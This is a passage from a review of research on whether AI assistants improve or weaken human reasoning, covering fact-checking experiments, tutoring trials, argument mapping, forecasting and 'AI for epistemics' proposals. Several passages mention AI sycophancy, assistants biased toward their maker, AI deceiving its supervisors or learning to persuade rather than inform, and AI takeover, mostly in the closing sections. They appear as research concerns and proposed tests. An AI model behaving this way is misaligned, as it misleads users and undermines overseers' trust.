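| AI-guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search (recruited separately) | 73.2% | 77.1% |

The first three rows are good evidence that a single session with this system taught people almost nothing about checking new claims. They also show no clear harm. Guiding people through the evidence worked no better than giving them a verdict, which is disappointing because many designers hope guidance will work better.

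The last row is less reliable. Only 46% of the people who searched for themselves came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been the keener or more able ones. One short session of searching seems unlikely to make people 16 points better at judging unfamiliar claims. Churina and colleagues acknowledge both the separate recruitment and the low return rate. The result justifies a randomised comparison, but it does not show that people learn better by searching unaided.

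Trattner reports a study that randomly assigned 552 participants to practise with sources or with one of two kinds of AI help. The AI gave its verdict either at the start or only after participants had judged the evidence themselves. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new health claims without AI. People who had judged the evidence first did slightly worse than people who had seen the verdict first, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The study had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone learned.

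### Surveys of critical thinking

Unlike these experiments, surveys reach many people in their ordinary work. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers how they used generative AI. According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants also reported spending less effort on producing material and more on verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into their work and overseeing the task.

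Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Younger people used the tools more and also scored lower, so part of the correlation may reflect age.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students whose reported AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand what they were studying. Prior experience with AI did not protect them. Students who were more comfortable with risk and more confident with computers used AI more, so Choudhuri and colleagues consider them more vulnerable.

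None of these surveys can show that AI made people worse at thinking. The cause could run the other way, since students who care little about understanding a course have an obvious reason to let AI do the coursework. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found only associations and recommend following students over time. That would help establish which came first, but it would not fix the study's reliance on students' descriptions of their own thinking habits. People often misjudge their own thinking, as the Turkish pupils did when they didn't notice that they had learned less.

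Even when people accurately report thinking less, the change may be harmless. Workers who put less effort into a routine email because AI drafts it well may think as hard as ever about everything else. Lee's survey is most useful for describing how work has changed, and it suggests that judging AI output is now a large part of many people's jobs.

### People and AI working together

If people could reliably tell good output from bad, a person with an AI should do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) examined this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them older than today's assistants. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate.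 Presumably people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

In more recent experiments with language models, people also got less out of a good assistant than they could have. In Trattner's study, the assistant was always right, but people using it scored 89% or 92%, depending on whether they saw its verdict first. Rani and colleagues used only news items that their chatbot had classified correctly in advance, and people who began with a wrong answer still kept it after 19% of the conversations. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got only 71% of the questions right when the chat offered a correct answer to every one, mostly because many never opened it.

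The researchers made sure the AI was right in these cases, so a person could only match it or do worse. The results therefore can't show how often people improve on a strong but fallible model. They do show that over-reliance isn't the only problem, since people also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice.

### When errors become rare

More accurate tools make it harder to judge their answers well. Suppose a user would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong without help, and a tool gives an answer to every question. The user spends three minutes checking each answer, or 50 hours in total. They correct half of the tool's errors but also replace 2% of its right answers with wrong ones.

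| Tool's error rate | Wrong answers if the user accepts everything | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers after checking | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 14 | 164 | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 10 hours |

Checking the worst tool's answers is clearly worthwhile, because the user and tool together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Checking the best tool's answers takes the user 50 hours and more than doubles the number of wrong answers. If a tool's error rate is below about 4%, this user would do better to accept everything.

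However, some mistakes may do more harm than others. With the best tool, checking prevents five errors and introduces about 20, so it is still worthwhile (ignoring the user's time) if each of the tool's errors does more than four times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer. This could easily be true if the tool's error is a missed cancer and a false alarm only leads to a second scan.

The table also assumes that the user goes on catching half of the errors. In practice the errors that remain in a better tool are likely to be subtler, and someone who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row will probably look less carefully. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models how this happens. A person's estimate of a tool's reliability is a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen:

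estimated reliability = (κ × stated reliability + number of answers seen to be right) ÷ (κ + number of answers seen)

Here κ (kappa) is the number of observed answers that would carry as much weight with that person as the original statement. Suppose someone hears that a tool is 80% reliable, gives that statement the weight of 10 answers, and then sees 40 right answers in a row. Their estimate rises to (8 + 40) ÷ 50, or 96%. The warning has lost most of its influence on their estimate, although it may have been accurate.

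Trattner predicts that people will then check less and therefore learn less about checking, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. If so, an assistant that is always right could teach people less than one they know can make mistakes, which Trattner calls the "accuracy paradox". So far Trattner has tested this only in simulations, which show what the theory implies but can't show that people behave that way. The prediction that people will check less has better support, since earlier research on automation found that people check an aid more after seeing it fail.

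### When it is reasonable to defer

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a tool answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The tool alone is right on 19% of questions (0.95 × 0.20), and the person alone is right on 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the tool is right about 83% of the time (19 out of 23), and a person who sticks with their own answer is usually wrong.

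The calculation changes for questions on which the person is unusually reliable. Someone who is right 99% of the time about their own job should be right in about 84% of their disagreements with the same tool. So it is reasonable for people to defer to the tool on some questions and not others, if they can tell which are which. Their confidence helps somewhat with this. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards, people who were 10 points more confident in an answer had 22% higher odds of being right. But they were about equally confident whether the AI had given them a right or wrong answer, so their confidence was little help in spotting the AI's errors.

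Users also need to know how accurate the tool is on the kind of question they are asking. A tool that is 95% accurate on average might be 99% accurate on common questions and 60% on unusual ones. People who can't judge the answers themselves have to rely on someone else's measurements of accuracy. The tool's mistakes must also be reasonably independent of the user's. If an assistant tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, its agreement is weak evidence that the user is right.

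General accuracy is not enough reason to trust a source that has an interest in the answer. A car salesman knows more about cars than most of his customers, but they would be unwise to let him decide whether they need a new one. A company could likewise build an assistant that is right about almost everything except the company's own products.

Even when all these conditions hold, people who defer may get a conclusion without understanding it. This hardly matters when they are checking a train time, but it matters more for a judge, who has to explain a decision to the people it affects, or a teacher, who has to answer follow-up questions.

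Deferring to an AI can be reasonable for one person without being reasonable for everyone. A doctor may be right to accept an AI's reading of a scan because their own check would add more mistakes than it removed. But if every doctor does this, nobody will notice when the AI's accuracy changes, and its measured accuracy was the reason for deferring to it. To detect such changes, a hospital could have a few specialists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer, which would also keep them in practice. This works only if the specialists or later test results can reveal the AI's errors, which may be much harder when people oversee AI systems that do research.

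## Tools and training that improve unaided reasoning

Specialists who read some scans without AI are maintaining a skill they already have. A more ambitious aim is to use a tool for a while, put it away and then reason better than before. Mental abacus training does this for arithmetic, after years of lessons. One of the better-studied aids for reasoning in words is a kind of diagram.

### Argument mapping

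Argument mapping means drawing an argument as a diagram, with each claim in its own box and lines showing which claims support or oppose which. Suppose someone writes that a museum should stop charging for entry because more people would come. With one objection added, a map of this argument would look like this:

- The museum should stop charging for entry.
  - Because: more people would come if entry were free.
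  - And (unstated): the extra visitors would be worth the lost ticket money.
    - However: ticket money pays for repairs to the collection.

The two claims directly under the conclusion form a single reason, because neither supports the conclusion without the other. The writer left one of them unstated, so whoever draws the map has to supply it. The map also shows what the objection is aimed at. Someone who raises the objection can agree that more people would come, but in conversation the two sides might argue about visitor numbers for some time before noticing that the objection doesn't dispute them.

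Students usually learn argument mapping over a semester, by using software to diagram the arguments in short texts. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), Tim van Gelder pooled 26 studies that tested students at the start and end of such a course. Scores on critical thinking tests rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 where mapping was the main activity and students did a lot of it. Students gain about 0.11 from a semester at university anyway, so van Gelder credits the courses with about 0.6. Another meta-analysis found a gain of 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general.

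Van Gelder's own group developed mapping software, and as of 2015 nobody had run a randomised trial. Before-and-after studies tend to overstate a course's benefit, though perhaps not by much. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis of all kinds of critical thinking teaching. The average gain was 0.39 in studies that only compared the same students before and after, and 0.30 in randomised experiments.

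*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which 105 first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The students worked in groups of two or three in class and spent more than five hours a week on mapping exercises, which they revised after an instructor commented on them. At the start and end of the semester, they and a control group of 56 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited the control group mainly from people who had wanted to join the seminar but had not got a place.

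The control students began with 17.4 correct answers on average and gained about 0.5. The seminar students began with 15.9 and gained 2.6. The difference between these gains was 2.1 questions, or 0.71 standard deviations. People who start lower tend to improve more on a second test, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to about 1.5 questions. A grader who did not know which course each student had taken also rated the seminar students' essays higher than those of students in a philosophy lecture course.

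The seminar students had spent a semester analysing arguments with close supervision, and the control students had not. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gain came from drawing diagrams. They also cite studies in which students who took mapping courses improved only slightly on LSAT questions, about a third as much as on the critical thinking test that most mapping researchers use. The two versions of that test share some identical or nearly identical questions, so students may do better the second time partly because they have seen some of the questions before. Van Gelder's average of 0.7 is therefore probably too high. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument diagrams, described the evidence as still needing consolidation. A semester of intensive mapping probably makes students better at analysing arguments, but equally intensive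 work without diagrams might do the same.

### Short lessons in forecasting

Unlike research on mapping, research on forecasting has random assignment and a test that lasts for months. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that one team ran on its own volunteers. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012, and could update their estimates as often as they liked.

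At the start of the forecasting year, the researchers randomly chose some volunteers to take a 45-minute lesson in probability. It taught them to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For example, if 3 out of 20 leaders in comparable trouble had lost power within a few months, a forecaster might start at 15% and adjust from there. The lesson also recommended averaging estimates from several sources and warned against overconfidence and other common mistakes.

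The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the actual outcomes. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The table gives average scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

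| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no lesson | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability lesson | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no lesson | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability lesson | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On a yes-or-no question, an improvement from 0.40 to 0.36 is like giving the outcome that occurred a 58% chance instead of 55%. That gain is small, but large for 45 minutes of training. Working in a team helped more. In the middle weeks of the first year, untrained team members scored 0.33, compared with 0.40 for untrained people working alone. But they still had their team when they made those forecasts, so the scores don't show whether teamwork improved their unaided reasoning.

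Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, extended the analysis to four tournament years and found that lessons of less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11%. Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each year, at least eight months after the lesson. The lesson also made their confidence more realistic. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and that training and teamwork together cut this to 1%.

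Forecasters could reread the lesson during the tournament, so the results don't show how well it would have worked from memory alone. They were also an unusual group, since all of them had degrees, almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and they had volunteered to spend months predicting politics. But the questions were new each year, so the trained forecasters must have learned something about how to forecast.

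### AI tutors that hold back the answer

An AI tutor is a chatbot instructed to teach, typically by asking what a student has tried and giving help one step at a time. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school experiment was an early example, but it did not improve pupils' exam scores. Some later trials have found gains.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had fewer than 200 Harvard students learn one physics topic in class and another at home from an AI tutor, in random order. The tutor had the correct solutions and was instructed to encourage students to try each step before revealing it. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. The comparison is demanding because students in class also attempted problems and got feedback instead of listening to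 a lecture. They took short tests at the end of each lesson, apparently without the tutor, so the result shows what they had just learned but not how much they remembered later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got the first question in a mathematics unit wrong received either a ready-made written hint or an online chat with a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. LearnLM asked questions to help pupils find their own mistakes. A human tutor checked each of the model's messages before sending it, and changed about a quarter of them.

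The most informative result comes from the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before getting any help. Pupils who had chatted with the AI got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The gap between the AI and the human tutors could be due to chance, but the AI's advantage over written hints is less likely to be. The human tutors most often changed the AI's messages because it kept asking questions when the pupil was losing patience, so an unsupervised AI might have done worse.

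*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and measured how much they improved on material from the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission. The AI tutors planned and taught the lessons themselves. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent to within a quarter of a standard deviation.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered whole university courses and about 7,200 students. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI aids for their own classes, mainly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly assigned some classes to start using the aids at once and others, the controls, to wait a term. They compared exam results with those of earlier years, using only exams that students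 took without AI. Results improved by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with AI than in the control classes. The margin of error ran from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' freedom to design their own aids, and contrast this with trials in which students did worse after using a generic chatbot. Their trial did not test this explanation, because no class received a generic chatbot for comparison. The aids also ranged from practice tutors to simulated clients for students to interview, and there were too few classes to show which kinds worked. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. But students most often said they valued the practice and exam preparation, so some of the gain may reflect better preparation for a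 particular exam.

To find out whether holding back answers matters, researchers have to compare two ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that did so. In four of them, researchers steered some students away from letting the AI do the work, in one case by requiring them to take notes, and those students scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, steering did not raise scores. Written guidance in one of those led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

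The Turkish experiment counts as one of the four successes because people who used the hint-giving chatbot did better than those who used the ordinary one. But they did no better than people who used books and notes, so steering people towards hints can prevent a decline in unaided performance without improving it.

### Explanations without a recommendation

An AI adviser can also explain the relevant facts without recommending anything. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using decisions about nutrition. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing, they chose better than people without help, but they did not learn. The result was the same when they chose first and saw the recommendation and explanation afterwards. But when they saw only an explanation and had to decide for themselves, they chose better and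 learned.

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people think harder about an explanation when they need it to decide. Someone who is told which of two meals to pick can ignore the reasons, but someone who is told only that beans are high in fibre has to work out which meal to pick. However, participants in these experiments learned about nutrition, not a way of reasoning that they could apply to other subjects.

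Later work suggests that the AI's recommendation does not always have to be withheld. Trattner describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people chose exercises for others. Some saw an explanation that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, while others saw one that only justified the AI's choice. Those who saw the contrast made better decisions on their own immediately afterwards. A contrasting explanation addresses the mistake a person is likely to make, which a general justification may not mention.

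Holding back the verdict doesn't guarantee learning either. In Churina and colleagues' experiment on checking news, people learned no more from being guided through the evidence than from being given a verdict. The results may differ because people can use a fact about fibre again at their next meal, whereas the evidence about one news story seldom helps them judge another.

### Go players after AlphaGo

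Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a term, but the board game Go provides a record of several years. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within about two years players could study at home with programs stronger than any human. They cannot consult these programs during a tournament game, so their tournament moves measure unaided performance.

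Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have made. The smaller the gap, the better the decision. Players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became better too.

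The study had no control group, because professionals everywhere got access to the programs at about the same time. The programs are still the most likely cause, since the improvement was rapid and came soon after they appeared.

It is harder to tell whether players understand the game better or have memorised what the programs play. A player who makes a move that no human had played before may have copied it from a program at home. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, found that professionals improved most early in the game and that their moves matched the program's more often. Memorising would produce this pattern, because the same positions recur often near the start of a game but rarely later.

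But memorised moves do not seem to explain all of the improvement. In *After AI beat them, professional Go players got better and more creative*, the essayist Henrik Karlsson (2023) reports an estimate by Shin and colleagues that about 40% of it came from moves players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60% from moves that differed from the program's choice. Players may have picked up general ideas from the programs, such as which parts of the board matter early on, and applied them in positions they had never studied. Knowing the opening by heart may also have left them more time to think about the rest of the game.

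### Why similar methods fail

In many of these successes, people tried the task before getting help. The Princeton students drew a map before an instructor commented on it, and a Go professional finishes a game before reviewing it with a program. But trying first is not enough, because Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned nothing when they made a choice and then saw the recommended one with an explanation. They had no further use for the explanation, whereas the Princeton students had to use the comments to revise their maps. An attempt may help most when people then have to act on the correction.

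Some people can also learn from work that an AI does for them. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can compare the AI's draft with the one they would have written and notice what is better about it, while a junior lawyer may have nothing to compare it with.

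Feedback does not always help either. Forecasters without the lesson could also see their scores and rankings, but taking part in an earlier year of the tournament did not make people significantly more accurate. A Brier score may arrive months after the forecast, and a bad one does not show which step in the reasoning went wrong, or even that any did, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. By contrast, an instructor's comment on an argument map points to a particular claim while the student still remembers why they put it there.

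Even long practice can fail to teach a skill if an AI does the part people are trying to learn. In the 12-week chess programme, students who could ask the AI for help at any time learned less than those who got tips only at moments the system chose. Wu and colleagues cite another chess study, in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or drew their attention to something.

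The forecasting lesson worked in under an hour, probably because its main advice, to look at similar past cases first, is a rule that an educated adult can follow straight away. Taking apart a philosophy paper, by contrast, involves many small judgements that few people could learn to make from a rule.

Most of these gains were near transfer, meaning improvement on tasks similar to the training. The forecasters became better at making new forecasts, the British pupils did better on the next unit of mathematics, and the university students did better in exams on the course they had just taken. The Princeton students transferred their skill furthest, from philosophy papers to law school questions, but that study did not use random assignment. None of the AI trials tested whether students reasoned better about subjects the AI had not taught.

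Skills like judging arguments and estimating probabilities are useful in almost every profession, even though they are not basic abilities. Van Gelder thought the main obstacle to teaching argument mapping more widely was a shortage of instructors who could give good feedback on students' maps, and hoped that software would eventually provide it. An AI assistant could now give that feedback. To test whether this works, researchers could randomly assign students to map arguments with AI feedback, analyse the same texts in prose with AI feedback, or take their usual courses, and then give them all LSAT questions several months later.

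## Proposals to improve human reasoning with AI

Argument mapping courses and AI tutors aim to improve how people reason on their own. Advocates of most proposals to improve human judgement with AI instead expect people to keep using the tools, and hope that companies, governments and voters will then make fewer serious mistakes, especially about AI itself. The idea of improving thought by improving its tools is much older than AI assistants.

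### From Engelbart to new concepts

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He listed four things that already extend our basic abilities: artefacts (physical tools, which would soon include personal computers), language, methods of working, and training in how to use the other three. He thought they had to develop together, because a change in one makes further changes in the others worthwhile.

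Engelbart's example is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like scanner that copies any line of an old draft into a new one. At first it only saves typing. But a writer who can rearrange a draft in minutes might begin by putting down thoughts in any order, then build up files of passages to reuse, and eventually manage more complicated arguments. The writer has to learn these methods. Perkins reported that when real word processors arrived, students mostly used them to fix spelling and grammar. This is what we would expect on Engelbart's account if people get a new tool without new methods or training.

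Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for his goal, but he denied "any attempt to increase native human intelligence". He thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. Most of what he promised was therefore an effect with a tool, although the person would keep the training and the new concepts.

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, put more weight on the concepts people use. They contrast outsourcing, in which people ask a computer for an answer such as the best move in Go, with "cognitive transformation", in which a computer gives people new ideas and operations to think with.

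"Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" uses a font design tool as its main example. A model trained on more than 50,000 fonts describes the shape of a letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. To make a control for boldness, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The program averages the numbers for each set and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. If the model used only two numbers and the bold fonts averaged (5, 2) and the ordinary ones (3, 1), the difference would be (2, 1). Adding half of it to a font at (4, 4) would give a slightly bolder font at (5, 4.5).

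When a user makes a capital A bolder, the model lowers the bar to keep the hole open, as professional designers do, although nobody programmed it to. A simpler program would thicken every stroke and soon fill in the hole. Carter and Nielsen think that people who use such controls can absorb them into their own thinking, as physicists did with the diagrams that Richard Feynman invented for interactions between light and matter.

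That would be an effect of the tool, but they offer only demonstrations, not experiments, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether a tool helps people think in new ways. The best-tested case of people learning to do a tool's operations in their heads is still the mental abacus, which children needed years of lessons to learn and which helped them with little besides arithmetic.

### The current proposals

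Much of the recent work comes from researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI. They call it "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people and institutions form, check and revise beliefs. Lukas Finnveden set out an agenda in two essays for Forethought, an organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI.

Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024) proposes AI systems that forecast events, help with philosophical questions and point out dishonest persuasion. Other proposed systems would search a person's stated views for contradictions, describe an opponent's position as the opponent would, or write exercises for habits of thought the user wants to practise. Finnveden also suggests setting up organisations that use AI to investigate important questions, and passing laws against manipulative AI. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes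 making AI better at finding the truth from helping people trust its findings to the right degree.

Forethought has since described specific tools in more detail. Its overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), also covers forecasts on demand, software that negotiates for its users, and systems that check whether parties are keeping an agreement.

### How the main tools would work

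Suppose a newspaper's website reports that a daily cup of coffee halves the risk of dementia. Each tool would deal with this article differently.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics would extend Community Notes to the whole internet. Community Notes lets contributors on the social network X add missing context to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful (Mahadevan, *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*). In Forethought's version, an AI would write the notes. On a newspaper article about a coffee study, for example, it might point out that the study found only a correlation. Another program would predict whether a broad range of the newspaper's readers would find the note helpful. If so, their browsers would display it at once, and their ratings would then show whether the prediction was right.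 Forethought guesses that covering a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading sentences. A program would split an article into claims, including those it only implies, and fetch the relevant passages from any work it cites. It would then look for problems such as loaded words or misrepresented sources, and underline the most serious ones. It might underline "halves", for example, and explain that the cited study reported a much smaller reduction. Writers could run the same program on their drafts.

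This would be expensive for one person. In Forethought's example, someone reads 600 sentences in an hour, and the program makes five requests to an AI about each sentence, using 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per request. That comes to 3 million tokens, which would cost anywhere from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. But a newspaper could pay once to have an article checked for all its readers.

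Reliability tracking would rate the people quoted in an article. A program would collect their past public statements, take a sample and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI would check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did. A reader might learn that a professor quoted about coffee is usually right about heart disease but tends to exaggerate findings on dementia.

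People would try to game such ratings. A commentator could get a perfect record by making only obvious predictions. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes their old ones. For vague statements, it would score each plausible meaning and average the results.

Provenance tracing would follow the claim back to its evidence. A program would look up the article's sources, then those sources' own sources, and infer any unstated links. It would rate the reliability of each step and check for sources that cite each other in a circle. It might trace the newspaper article to a press release, and from there to a single survey of 300 people. Forethought warns that an AI's errors could accumulate along such a chain. If the AI got each link right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get a whole five-link chain right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

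A reader might also ask a chatbot about coffee, and would then need to know how far to trust it. To help with this, Forethought proposes public tests of AI honesty. In a flip test, researchers ask an AI the same question twice and change only whose interests are at stake. For example, they could describe a safety failure at the company that made the AI, then an identical failure at a rival, and compare how harshly it judges them. They could also change the user's apparent opinion to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers would also check whether events the AI gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Published rankings would give developers a reason to improve, and Forethought would vary the tests now and then so that developers couldn't simply train their models to pass them.

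Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on personal assistants describes a "guardian angel" that warns people before they make a mistake. It would run in the background of a user's email, documents and phone, checking for common problems, such as a message that leaks private information, and for signs that the user was tired or in a hurry. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it would do nothing, show a small mark, ask a question or give a full warning with alternatives. Forethought suggests starting with a plug-in that catches angry emails.

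Other assistants would brief people before a decision, coach them by asking questions, or plan a course of study around the gaps in their knowledge. Forethought admits that these dedicated tools might be no better than ordinary chatbots, and that people won't tolerate a guardian angel until it is very reliable.

### What people have built and funded

Of these proposals, AI-written notes are the furthest along. The blogger nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes a system, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), that wrote the first AI note to win public approval on X. According to Mahadevan, who runs another AI note writer and publishes its work step by step, bots now write about half of all notes on X. As with any other note, X shows only those that human raters approve. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a review of such systems,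 reports that other major platforms are adopting them as an alternative to professional fact-checking.

The other tools exist mostly as prototypes. Forethought says early versions of reliability tracking exist, as do programs that assess rhetoric, though when it wrote, nobody had yet built those programs into a smooth reading experience. In forecasting, Finnveden reported in 2024 that the funder Open Philanthropy had paid the company FutureSearch to develop tests for AI forecasters, and that the forecasting site Metaculus was running a series for bots only.

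FLF has also paid people to try out ideas. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work in 2025. In 2026, FLF set aside about $200,000 in prizes for *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, a competition to find ways of using AI to reason about difficult cases. These sums are enough for prototypes, but hardly enough for the large trials needed to find out whether a tool improves anyone's decisions.

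### The argument for starting now

The case that Finnveden and Forethought make rests on four premises:

1. People will soon make very important decisions about AI.
2. They would make better decisions if they understood their situation better.
3. AI can help them understand it.
4. Work done now will affect how much it helps.

The decisions they have in mind include how far to trust AI systems that might try to seize power, how countries should coordinate if AI progress speeds up, and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. The main difficulty is that AI may become dangerous before it becomes good at advising people about the danger, and Finnveden acknowledges that nobody knows which will come first. Even a good tool can't improve decisions that people make before they learn to trust it. Finnveden concludes that researchers should speed up the development of AI advice, but that helps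 only if it doesn't also bring the danger sooner.

An AI that forecasts and plans well could also be better at AI research, or at deceiving the people who supervise it. Finnveden therefore prefers methods that draw out an AI's existing knowledge over methods that give it new abilities. He also prefers work on understanding, such as forecasting and policy analysis, over work on building new technology. He recommends against research on training models with artificial data, because it would do too much to advance AI capabilities in general.

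These rules are sensible but hard to apply cleanly, because an AI trained on a huge number of forecasting questions would probably get better at other kinds of reasoning too. Finnveden expects such training to help developers draw out existing abilities more than it adds hidden ones, but says he isn't fully confident.

Finnveden thinks better understanding would improve decisions because most of the risk from AI comes from "unforced errors". Almost nobody in power wants AI to take over, so a takeover would probably happen because people in power had underestimated the risk. He says his own estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about it. This is one person's judgement, and people can understand a risk and take it anyway. A company that thinks its next model is risky may still release it if it expects a rival to release something worse.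 Better forecasts would not remove that incentive, although tools for negotiating and checking agreements might weaken it.

People also have to want to know the truth. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) suggested that motivating them may be most of the work, because people who feel threatened tend to say and believe whatever maintains their alliances. Forethought concedes that its coaching tool may appeal least to the people who need it most, including leaders of governments and AI companies.

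Even a willing user may end up persuaded instead of informed. Developers can check a forecast against what happens, but they can't check a philosophical argument that way. If they train an AI to give answers that people find helpful, it may learn to give answers that people find convincing. In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought calls this one of the two biggest risks of rapid progress on these tools. The other is that people will come to trust a poor tool early and stay with it, partly because it advises them to.

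Users can't be expected to notice an AI's errors by themselves. Shaw and Nave's participants followed four out of five of the wrong answers they saw, even though the questions were short puzzles. Finnveden suggests testing whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with an AI. Researchers could also instruct an AI to mislead people as subtly as possible about the future, and see whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, an AI with aims of its own could probably mislead them too. Both tests measure how accurate people's beliefs are, which is much more informative than asking whether they liked the tool.

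The strongest objection to working on this now is that good tools may arrive anyway. AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their models more accurate. General methods that use more computing power have also repeatedly outperformed methods built on human expertise, a pattern researchers call the "bitter lesson". Finnveden expects much of the work that improves AI reasoning today to be irrelevant within a couple of years. Forethought adds that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

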